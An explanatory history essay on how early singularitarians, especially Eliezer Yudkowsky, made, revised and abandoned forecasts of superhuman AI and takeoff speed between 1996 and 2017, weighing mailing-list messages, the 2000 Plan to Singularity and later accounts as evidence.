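# How Early Singularitarians Revised or Disowned Their Forecasts of Superhuman AI

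## Who the singularitarians were and what they predicted

The singularitarians were a small circle of technology enthusiasts who, around the year 2000, expected people to build machines smarter than any human within one or two decades and wanted to speed this up. They met mostly on internet mailing lists. They used the term "the Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it. Many of them also thought that going from a machine roughly as capable as a person to one far beyond any person would take weeks or less. The earliest of their dates have passed without such a machine. Some singularitarians disowned old essays, others picked a later year or stopped naming years, and some kept believing that the final step would be very fast.

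An earlier definition of "Singularitarian" covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about. He graded that work: 25 per cent for helping when a chance turned up, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He also excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity. He used the word "posthumanist" for a person who hoped to be the first human mind copied into a computer and to leave everybody else behind.

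He was also in a hurry because he believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would lead to a "planetwide and very short war", and that AI had to be built first. So a year in this literature can be a guess about when something will happen or a deadline for making it happen, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The lists and the institute

The movement developed on the Extropy Institute's Extropians mailing list. Its subscribers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and most leaned libertarian. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. The list's better-known members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who became one of the movement's most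 persistent internal critics.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to act, with the purpose of bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Extropians had complained, he wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), that the old list had too little practical discussion, too few members with the resources to act, and too many poor posts. He approved each subscriber to the new list himself and banned debate about ethics or about whether a given future was desirable. He thought the movement had plenty of intelligent people but very little money, so he was willing to accept less dedication from "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

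A third list, SL4, followed on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on a scale that Yudkowsky had devised. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* explains that people place themselves on the scale by asking which future technologies they can face with "calm acceptance". Superhuman AI is at the top. Announcing the list's first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, for members who preferred advanced subjects to repeating the basics. The Extropy Institute lent the server for that chat, and two years later SL4's chat page still noted the "considerable overlap" between its visitors and those of the Extropian room. Because the three lists drew largely the same people, a forecast that appears on all of them has not been independently confirmed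 three times.

The singularitarians gained an organisation on 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant well disposed to humans. The institute planned to build this AI itself. Its mission changed several times after 2006, and by 2013, when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its stated aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence would have a positive impact, whoever created it.

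Five people's forecasts matter most here. Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. He had first come across the word "Singularity", which became the movement's central term, in a book by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and popular author who bases his forecasts on long-run trends in computing. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (Wei Dai, 2010, *everything-list and the Singularity*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, directed research at the Singularity Institute from 2007 to 2010 while he led the open-source AI project OpenCog.

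### Seed AI and takeoff

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers traces the singularitarians' central argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This cycle is called the intelligence explosion.

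The singularitarians turned this into an engineering plan. They reasoned that a program didn't have to start out brilliant if it could improve itself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that would begin "dumber than human", redesign itself to be a little smarter, and use the extra intelligence for the next redesign, until it passed human ability.

How long would that take? A short piece of arithmetic from "Staring into the Singularity" gives a feel for it. Suppose computers as fast as human brains take over the job of designing computers, and need two years to double their own speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to

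2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the speed, on paper, is infinite. A rise that takes years is a soft takeoff. Now begin the same series with a program that rewrites its own code and needs only a week for the first doubling. The sum is two weeks, and that is a hard takeoff, the kind that runs its course in hours, days or weeks.

The weak point in the example is its assumption that doubling thinking speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first round took two years and each later round took 90 per cent as long as the one before, the series would add up to twenty years instead of four. If the rounds did not shorten at all, there would be no explosion, only the steady exponential growth already familiar in the computer industry. Hanson attacked this assumption in a debate on the Extropians list in September 1998, preserved as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*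 (1998). He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching increase in the pace of hardware improvement, and that no one would expect doubling the number of computer researchers next year to halve the time to the next generation of chips. Damien Sullivan, another member, granted that computers already help to design their successors but asked why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

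Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the arithmetic to illustrate feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. He thought it understated the case because it left out nanotechnology and quantum computing and, most importantly, counted only faster thought, not better thought. By August 1999 he was describing a takeoff through a networked seed AI and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory. He wrote in *Re: Singularity?* that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic", then added, "Or at least that's the idea."

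In the 1998 debate, Vinge sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely. He ranked no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Yudkowsky thought the speed of a takeoff depended on the route to superhuman intelligence. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he wrote that surgery to raise human intelligence would have a "relatively long takeoff time" because the methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy. He expected superhuman AI to come first.

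### How soon and how fast

Hanson opened the 1998 debate hoping to pin Vinge down, and gave up after more than a week ("O.K. Uncle"). He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about "how soon" superhuman intelligence would come and "how fast" things would change afterwards, but would defend neither. These are separate claims. The arrival date is the year in which superhuman AI appears, and the takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from roughly human to far beyond. In Yudkowsky's arithmetic, computers would match the human brain in about 2035, and moving that date to 2060 would not change the length of his four-year takeoff.

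Two days later Yudkowsky made both claims in a single message. Given computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could have an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". With much less computing power, he allowed ten years. The first claim is hard to score because he never had the support it assumed. The second predicts how quickly the Singularity would follow but gives no year for it.

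A missed date does not by itself refute a prediction of a fast takeoff. Suppose someone predicted superhuman AI in 2010 and a takeoff lasting one week. If 2010 ended without superhuman AI, the date was wrong, but the takeoff prediction was still untested because no takeoff had begun.

A missed date can still count against a forecast of rapid improvement if both rest on the same premise. Hanson read Yudkowsky's case as resting on "a few big wins", a handful of insights that would unlock the rest. If intelligence works that way, a small team might build superhuman AI early, and the machine might then improve rapidly. Hanson thought the history of AI pointed instead to many small insights that take years to accumulate, in which case superhuman AI would come late and improve slowly. Each year without a big win is evidence for Hanson's view of both the date and the speed, though weak evidence,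 since the big win may simply be hard to find.

Anyone can check a predicted date once it arrives, but a claim about takeoff speed cannot be proved wrong until machines reach human level. A forecaster can hold such a claim for decades without facing contrary evidence, so beliefs about speed should last longer than dates do, whether or not they are true.

The lists never agreed on a date. In September 2000 J. R. Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, quoted a text that put the Singularity "10 to 140 years from now", depending on which expert one asked. A month later another Extropian, Andrew Lias, complained that believers in human-like AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with over-confident estimates, and Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, passed the complaint on with approval. The subject line suggests that Yudkowsky's estimates had set off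 the thread.

### Five things to do with an old forecast

A hypothetical forecaster who wrote in 2000 that superhuman AI would arrive by 2015, and that the last step would take a week, could later revise or disown that forecast.

- Withdraw the text: "This essay no longer represents my views."
- Move the date: "I now expect it around 2035."
- Stop giving dates: "It is coming, and I have no idea in which decade."
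- Recast the date as a goal: "2015 was the year we were working towards, never the year I thought likely."
- Keep the claim: "The last step will take a week, as I said in 2000."

Her essay made more than one claim, so she can do several of these at once. She might move the date but keep the week, for example. Withdrawing a text is the most sweeping of the five and also the least informative, since readers can seldom tell from a notice at the top of a page which sentences the author no longer believes. Recasting has to be checked against the original wording, because if she called 2015 a target from the start, she has revised nothing. The same question applies to *The Plan to Singularity*, which had a target of 2010.

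### What counts as evidence

The best evidence is a dated message to a mailing list, because other people received it at the time and its author cannot quietly revise it later. One such message helps establish when the Singularitarian list launched. Yudkowsky's charter for the list gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines repeats 11 March, but that day was a Thursday. He sent the announcement on Monday 5 April and asked people in it not to post until 11 April, which was a Sunday, so "March" is almost certainly a slip for "April".

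People wrote messages quickly and for effect. Yudkowsky often ended his with the disclaimer "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know." A message proves what someone wrote on a certain day, but readers can only infer what he privately expected.

Version notes on documents are also good evidence of when Yudkowsky changed his mind, if read with care. *The Plan to Singularity* carries a note that much of it has become obsolete since the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000, along with Yudkowsky's reasons. The surviving copy dates from 25 April 2001, so the note alone places the change only within a nine-month period, but Timelines dates it to 1 September 2000. *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, with a revision on 19 April 2001. In one passage Yudkowsky looks forward to the creation of the Singularity Institute, so he must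 have written it before the end of July 2000. In another he explains that "the invention of Friendly AI" has complicated his old certainty that a superintelligence would be ethical. He had released the first public version of his long treatise on Friendly AI on 18 April 2001, the day before the revision. The second passage was therefore probably written more than a year after 1 January 2000, and quoting it as his opinion on that date would get the order of his thinking wrong.

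Authors' later accounts are the weakest of the three, though often the only source for why somebody changed his mind. The writer knows how things turned out and usually has a position to defend. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on a reunion debate between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the Extropians list. Its writer, a self-described member of the "hardline pro-AI camp", recalls that Yudkowsky used to be an evangelist for superintelligence and then changed his mind "very radically". That fits the old messages, without which it would be only one partisan's memory of another. Memories were also uncertain at the reunion itself, where both Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg said that they might have originated the paperclip maximizer, the hypothetical AI that destroys humanity because it wants the atoms for paperclips.

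## The Plan to Singularity and its 2010 target

Yudkowsky released *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. According to Timelines, subscribers to the Singularitarian list had heard about it the previous September, under the title "Creating the Singularity". Much of its 403 kilobytes deals with practical matters such as software patents, fundraising and how to write for journalists. In *SITE*, his announcement to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

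The Plan to Singularity set a target of 2010, though Yudkowsky wrote that 2005 would be preferable. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, and warned that the target was "not the most likely date". It was his estimate of the deadline for beating nanotechnology. In an appendix, he gave 2020 as his best guess for AI if progress continued at its current rate, so it is a mistake to cite the Plan as a prediction of superhuman AI by 2010.

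### The route

Yudkowsky thought the founders of AI had settled on theories of the mind that promised success with small teams and feeble computers because that was all they had. The only precedent he respected was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in fields from game-playing to circuit design. He wrote that "a true mind is simply too complex to be developed by any one project," at least on a realistic budget, so most of the work had to come from outsiders. Volunteers would help write the core as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and businesses would develop it further because it saved them money on ordinary programming.

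The plan has fourteen technical stages, which come down to roughly this:

- Volunteers and a few paid staff build Flare, a new programming language that stores programs as XML, a text format that anyone can extend with extra labels. A program could then carry notes about what its own parts are for.
- Alongside it they build Aicore, a general framework for reasoning. A company that wants help with, say, cash-flow analysis writes a module describing cash flow, and Aicore supplies the planning and prediction.
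- After some years of this, the AI understands code well enough to translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. At that point it can also rewrite itself.
- The Singularity Institute takes the best version of Aicore, removes the shortcuts that made it commercially usable, and develops it into a seed AI, which Yudkowsky named Elisson.
- The institute runs Elisson on its own machines, or rents a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of "a couple of million bucks".

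Ten weeks before the plan was published, Yudkowsky (1999) had a different last step in mind. In a "hoped-for timeline" dated 18 October 1999 in *>H*, he imagined the seed AI starting up on 8 January 2008, on spare processor time that computer owners around the world had donated to charity. By the published plan, he had given up on running it across the Internet, partly because he feared that public exposure would invite regulation.

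Yudkowsky gave durations only for the early stages, and called them "wild guesses". He hoped for a first open-source release of Flare within a year and a version of Aicore that did something impressive within two or three. He did not expect many users for at least four years, which he said made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". In a single sentence, he allotted the remaining six years to everything else, including the self-rewriting compiler and the seed AI itself. He thought it "pointless and unrealistic" to schedule these later stages in detail. He had therefore started from 2010 and given the hardest stages the time that was left, rather than reaching the date by adding up estimates of the work.

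### Where the deadline came from

In an appendix on "navigation", his word for choosing between possible futures, Yudkowsky estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if nobody made a special effort to speed it up. He called this "CRNS" time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each estimate also assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived first.

| Technology | Estimated arrival at the current rate |
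|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a human mind to a computer | 2020 |
| Uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology estimate started from a guess by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea. *Wired* had quoted Drexler in 1995 as expecting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky combined this with other expert guesses to draw a curve that gave a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds point to 2010 or earlier, citing reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

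Yudkowsky estimated that AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology and that uploading was about thirty years behind. He thought money could speed AI up fairly easily but judged it "basically impossible" to make uploading arrive first, so his plan was to build AI.

His preference for 2005 also follows from his numbers. If the probability outside each range on his original curve is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had about a 17 per cent chance of arriving before 2007 and a smaller chance of arriving before 2005. After he moved the curve, it had at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2010, so a team that finished on target that year would have had no better than an even chance of being in time. Elsewhere in the plan he conceded that the real deadline might be "more on the order of 2005", which he called "damned tenuous", and said he would be overjoyed to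 have until 2020.

He made some provision for losing the race. Small colonies in space might keep the species alive, but he put more faith in designing a seed AI in advance for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, so that brute force could make up for a crude design. His model was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by examining what he put at two billion moves a second, against Kasparov's two. If this worked, the gap between nanotechnology and the Singularity would be little longer than the time it took to build such computers. A team that missed the deadline could therefore still win if civilisation held together for that long.

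### The nanotechnology catastrophe

Yudkowsky had already explained why he expected a catastrophe in a message of 5 January 1999, when he was 19. He argued that nuclear deterrence works because rivals can see each other's weapons coming and gain little by striking first. A country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible warning, would gain more from using them, and would have a better chance of a successful first strike. He thought nuclear powers that saw this coming might attack before the weapons were ready. "So the world will blow up," he wrote. "This is the logical consequence." He saw humanity's main hope as "a quick kill via AI".

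Billy Brown, another member of the list, had argued that a nuclear war could at worst set industry back to its pre-World War II level for a couple of decades, and that a Singularity would still follow. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that humanity would do better the second time, since he guessed that nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet. A year later, in the plan, he agreed that nuclear war probably wouldn't wipe out humanity and put the delay at ten to fifty years, but his projection of a future without intervention still "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

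A few lines later, he admitted that he found it hard to picture the "specific descent into chaos". He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, but saw only "a significant probability" that humanity would die out. This leaves room for survivors, so it doesn't quite match his earlier statement, which reads like a certainty.

People who compile failed forecasts often credit Yudkowsky with a figure above 70 per cent. The entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in one anonymous online archive gives this as the chance that someone would develop molecular nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015, and adds that he expected it to kill everyone by default. The wording is hard to trace to a dated original, but the number fits the plan. With the same even split as before, his original curve gives nanotechnology roughly an 80 per cent chance of arriving in those years. That is the probability of the technology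 arriving, which is easy to misread as the probability of extinction. The plan does mention a 30 per cent chance of "nanowar", but only as a made-up number in a worked example about choosing between actions. He described the chance of the disaster itself in words such as "likely" and "significant".

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel cited the forecast as evidence that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic predictions.

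### The notice of September 2000

Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete eight months after its publication and five weeks after he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He had become bolder since writing it rather than more cautious.

In the plan he had argued that a private effort "probably won't be enough" to reach the necessary speed and that "it'll take an industry". In the notice he wrote that the industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently plan to develop its AI as open source. A private research team would design the seed AI, and the technological timeline had shrunk to three stages. He had thus withdrawn the plan's main strategic premise, that building a mind was too large a job for any single project.

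He explained that he now understood seed AI better and might be able to build one with fewer resources. He cited version 2 of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had first released that May. According to Timelines, he "rushed" it out for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology. The notice cites no working program or outside cost estimate. A better design on paper can be a good reason to try a cheaper route first, but it is weak evidence that the route will succeed, because a software project's unforeseen costs tend to appear when people start writing the code.

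The notice gives no new date, and Yudkowsky left the 2010 target in the text below it. The revision therefore made the forecast more optimistic about the money and labour required, and by implication about the chance of meeting the target. He hedged these changes, writing that the industry "may" be unnecessary and that better understanding "may" lower the cost. If seed AI proved harder than he expected, the old strategy would still be "a valid fallback plan".

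The fallback was a reasonable way to build AI eventually, but Yudkowsky did not mention that it no longer fitted the deadline that had prompted the plan. The industrial route already needed all ten years to finish by 2010, and longer if the early stages ran late. If the institute had tried the private route for three years and then switched back, the same schedule would have ended in 2013, by which time, on his own estimates, nanotechnology would probably have arrived.

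### What became of the parts

The institute kept Flare after the notice, formally launching its development on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and obtaining the flare.org domain that December. It officially cancelled the project in 2003, though Timelines gives no reason. Yudkowsky had called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project on the timeline, one he could hand to another programmer so that it would not have to wait for his own time. He had also intended it to bring in contacts and credibility that would help Aicore later.

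Yudkowsky had been undecided about whether the plan needed Flare. Early versions of Aicore could run in an existing language, so in that sense the plan did not have to wait for Flare. But he also wrote that a seed AI would need a self-optimizing compiler, and that this meant Flare. By 2003 he may have had a design that no longer needed the language. Either way, the institute abandoned the plan's simplest component before he had hoped to have a sizeable user base. The cancellation is therefore evidence against the plan's early schedule, but much weaker evidence about whether seed AI is possible.

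Timelines has no entry for a release of Aicore. The private team that was supposed to replace the industry did not come together quickly either. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality, presumably to attract them. The institute helped found Goertzel's OpenCog in 2008, but that project grew out of code from Goertzel's own circle and did not obviously draw on the 2000 plan.

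The institute was the part of the plan that lasted. Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start work, but said he was "extremely reluctant" to found it because he lacked the personality for it and wanted to write the AI.

### Which claims later events could test

His dates for nanotechnology were forecasts with probabilities attached, and he gave only about a 2 or 3 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2020. The technology he meant, which included molecular machines that copy themselves, had not arrived by then. One miss on a 95 per cent interval could be bad luck, but he had already moved his estimate earlier because of recent news, which made it less accurate.

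Yudkowsky claimed that war would follow if people developed nanotechnology. Nobody can check that claim until they do. He was wrong to expect the danger so soon, but the passing years don't show whether his 1999 reasoning about deterrence and first strikes was right.

The 2020 estimate for AI also failed. Yudkowsky used "AI" here to mean the full Singularity, and no machine had produced one by 2020. His estimate assumed that nobody intervened, but the intervention he had in mind would have brought AI forward. Since AI was late even with the institute trying to hurry it, the original estimate was too early. He gave no range, so it is impossible to say how surprised he should have been.

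The institute missed its 2010 target, but this would refute Yudkowsky's forecast only if he had claimed that he would probably meet it, and he had not. He thought the plan was plausible if work started soon and money arrived, and he wrote that a small staff might not be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010. He also thought that the same staff, given unlimited time, could "probably" get all the way to the Singularity. That is a very strong claim, but it has no deadline, so no missed date can refute it.

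The September 2000 notice is almost as hard to test. Someone would have had to assemble a small private team and let it try in order to show that such a team could not build a seed AI, and in 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for programmers.

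## Yudkowsky's changing dates for the Singularity

The 2010 target was one of about a dozen dates Yudkowsky gave for the Singularity between 1996 and 2002. Some were forecasts, some were targets or hopes, and a few are known only from other people's recollections or quotations. After 2002 he mostly stopped naming years. In 2021 he published a long attack on forecasts derived from computing power, a method he had once used.

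### The dates from 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky's earliest date is the hardest to check because he kept revising the essay said to contain it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996. He gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" but did not give a year. Later accounts say that the essay gave 2021. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the forum LessWrong, wondered why an essay from 1996 mentioned an institute founded in 2000. The answer was that the oldest copy anyone there could find was an update from 2000.

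The version people usually cite, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out later still, on 27 May. In it, Yudkowsky asked what happens when computing speeds double every two years and AIs do the research. He wrote that he did not "project" a year but had a "target date". He wanted the Singularity in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, a thousand times the $100,000 he had once said it would cost to get started. He added that the institute would like to finish in "2008 or so".

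Two more dates come from Jim Fehlinger, a correspondent who wrote in January 2001 that Yudkowsky had first given 2035 (if he recalled correctly), then 2025, and was now giving 2008. Yudkowsky did not correct him. The 2035 date has some support, since Yudkowsky's takeoff arithmetic had computers matching the brain in about that year. No dated statement supports the 2025 date.

In order, the dates look like this:

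| When he gave it | Year | Kind of date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 2021 | Forecast | Later accounts of the essay |
| Before 2001 | 2035, then 2025 | Forecast | Fehlinger's memory |
| 5 October 1997 | 2008 | "Most probable" year | His message |
| 1999 | 2020 | "Most realistic estimate" | His own quotation in 2021 |
| September 1999 | 2020 | Forecast if others did the work | His message |
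| September 1999 | 2005 | Hope | His message |
| 18 October 1999 | January 2008 | Hope | His message |
| 1 January 2000 | 2010 | Target | His announcement and plan |
| 17 January 2001 | 2008, perhaps as late as 2020 | Forecast | His message |
| 2001 | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast | Quotation on an anonymous website |
| 27 May 2001 | 2005, or about 2008 | Target | Quotation in a later online discussion |
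| 22 January 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Forecast | His message |

The anonymous website is the archive of failed forecasts, and its entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* is also the source of the nanotechnology figure. The entry's wording is third-hand, because the compiler cites Garfinkel, who was quoting Yudkowsky. The range agrees with the January 2002 message, so the substance is probably right.

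In 1997 Yudkowsky called 2008 the most probable year for the Singularity. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the realistic estimate, and by January 2001 he had returned to 2008. These changes partly reflect the conditions he attached. In September 1999 he explained that AI researchers would need until 2020 "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". With him in charge, he hoped for 2005.

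Yudkowsky also named 2008 in six statements over a little more than four years, as a forecast, a hope or a target. His reasons for it changed completely in that time, which suggests he was more attached to the year than to any argument for it.

### How he first arrived at 2008

In the autumn of 1997 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had reached a date of 2008 for the Singularity by his "oddest calculating method yet". In 1980, he believed, the expected date had been 2035, and by 1995 it was 2020, so it had moved a year earlier for every year that passed. If that continued, the 25-year wait remaining in 1995 would shrink by two years every year and run out after twelve and a half years, around the start of 2008. Yudkowsky found this "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

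Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky, who had lent out his books, answered from memory. He credited the calculation to the roboticist Hans Moravec and dated it to 1980 "or thereabouts", though possibly 1984. If the forecast came from 1984, the same method gives about 2006. The method draws a line through only two points, and with one of them uncertain, it can't support a forecast to the year.

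Finney also objected that people had been predicting AI in 20 to 30 years since the 1950s, and that they tend to put their wonders at that distance because nobody can see so far ahead. Yudkowsky dismissed the early forecasts as "wild optimism, not an extrapolation based on previous rates of progress". To the suggestion that forecasters choose safely distant dates, he replied, "2008? How safe is that?" When Finney predicted that chipmakers would hit a wall within ten years, Yudkowsky answered "Yawn" and listed possible replacements for silicon, from diamond disk drives to quantum computing.

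Yudkowsky's 2008 date was only eleven years away, which was a fair reply to the charge of choosing a date too remote to embarrass anyone. But being easy to refute didn't make the date more likely to be right. Finney's observation that the Singularity stays 20 to 30 years away proved more accurate in 2008.

### Four reasons for moving the date

In a message of January 2001, Fehlinger, who would be 83 in 2035, said he was pleased that the Singularity was now expected before he paid off his mortgage. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or a new kind of hardware, and guessed software. Yudkowsky warned him not to stop paying the mortgage, since the range still ran to 2020, but said that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He gave four reasons for the shift.

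Yudkowsky's main reason for the earlier date was a design idea. He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to run a seed AI, as a celebration in the distant future. Now, he wrote, "I figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary computers. If he was right, this would justify a much earlier date, but nobody had built any of it. The same confidence in an untested design had led him to mark the Plan obsolete four months before.

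Yudkowsky also revised his estimate of the brain's computing power. He had concluded that the brain needs so many neurons working at once only because each one is slow, and that a machine could work with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the power.

Only one of his reasons was an observation about the world. He wrote that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected", and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the Singularity idea. Others could have checked this, but his message gave no examples. Nanotechnology was also an odd reason to expect AI sooner, because in the Plan it had mainly been the danger that AI had to beat. It might bring faster computers, but he had just said he needed less computing power than he used to think.

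The last reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question he was asking. Instead of asking how absurd it was to imagine that he would ever collect any Social Security, he now asked how soon he had to do something to get it done before the Singularity.

The two questions call for different dates even from someone whose beliefs stay the same. A person might think there is a 10 per cent chance of a Singularity by 2008, a 50 per cent chance by 2020 and a 90 per cent chance by 2035. Asked when she can safely write off her pension, she would say 2035. Asked by when she should have finished anything she wants to do first, she might say 2008. Some of the gap between Yudkowsky's 2035 and his 2008 may come from this change of question. It can't explain the whole gap, because he now ruled out 2025 as well, and someone who had only changed the question would still have given 2025 a fair chance.

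In October 1997, before he had the design he cited in 2001, Yudkowsky had already called 2008 the most probable year. The four reasons may explain why he returned to 2008 after giving 2020 in 1999, but they can't explain how he first arrived at that date.

### What the computing-power cut was worth

Of Yudkowsky's reasons, only the re-estimate includes a number, so its effect can be calculated. The calculation below is not in his message.

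Yudkowsky lowered the estimated computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or about 10 to 13.3 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, the machines needed would be available about 20 to 27 years sooner.

- Starting from 2035, the new date is between 2008 and 2015.
- Starting from 2025, it is between 1998 and 2005.

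The date 2008 is 17 years earlier than 2025 and 27 years earlier than 2035, so the re-estimate could account for the whole change. Applying the cut to 2035 also gives exactly the "more likely" range that he gave a year later. That may be a coincidence, because he never published such a calculation and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling every year, the cut makes the date only 10 to 13 years earlier, which turns 2035 into 2022 to 2025.

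The result from 2025 is more awkward for him. If the necessary hardware was due between 1998 and 2005, it either existed already or soon would, and the remaining obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the program. Hardware trends can't predict when people will learn that, so his forecast of 2008 then depended on his claim to have worked it out himself.

His argument for the cut was reasonable but incomplete. He estimated that the brain's components run at 200 steps per second. He pointed out that a spreadsheet on a processor that slow would also need massively parallel hardware, even though its sums take little computation. A fast processor could do the same steps one after another. But this only shows that a machine could need less computing power than the brain. To say how much less, Yudkowsky would have had to know which of the brain's operations a program could do in sequence, and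 he had no program to measure.

### The last range

On 22 January 2002 another correspondent asked Yudkowsky for an update. The correspondent believed that Yudkowsky had once predicted a hard takeoff in 2006, and had found a range of 2008 to 2025 from the year before in the archives. Yudkowsky did not remember the 2006 prediction but was willing to take the correspondent's word for it. "Currently it's 2005-2020," he wrote, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015."

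The correspondent took more care than most but still got Yudkowsky's upper limit wrong. In January 2001 the limit was 2020, and 2025 had come up only as a date too late to worry about. Lists of old forecasts copied from one another probably contain many similar errors.

This seems to be the last time he gave a range of years for the Singularity as his current view. He doesn't appear to have announced that he was stopping. The closest thing to an announcement is a remark of uncertain origin that begins, "A few years back I would have said 2005 to 2020." He went on to explain that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the Singularity didn't seem very likely to fall outside it.

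This quotation can be traced only to an online discussion of dates collected by the writer Kevin Kelly, where a reader reported finding it on Google but did not name the original source. But both ranges exactly match those in the January 2002 message, so the quotation is very probably genuine, and "a few years back" must mean about 2002.

The remark also shows that Yudkowsky made the range by starting with a feeling about the likely years and widening it until the ends felt improbable. That is a respectable way to express a guess, but nobody could recompute the range from his reasons. He had evidently given it up, since he wrote "I would have said", but the surviving text doesn't include his reasons for doing so or what he believed instead.

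Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes the January 2002 forecast, but he was writing about his work in general and did not mention his predicted dates for the Singularity.

At least one reader thought Yudkowsky still had a rough date in mind. In an online discussion of whether "I don't know" counts as a forecast, the reader recalled him saying that he gave half his planning effort to a Singularity before 2040 and half to one after, but put a question mark beside the year. If the memory is accurate, Yudkowsky had moved his middle estimate by about thirty years without publishing a new forecast.

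### The fire alarm and the bet

In October 2017, Yudkowsky defended his silence about dates in an essay called "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual work that people do. The essay starts with a psychology experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, 10 per cent did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also makes it socially acceptable to leave. He did not expect any event to do the same for AGI before it was too late.

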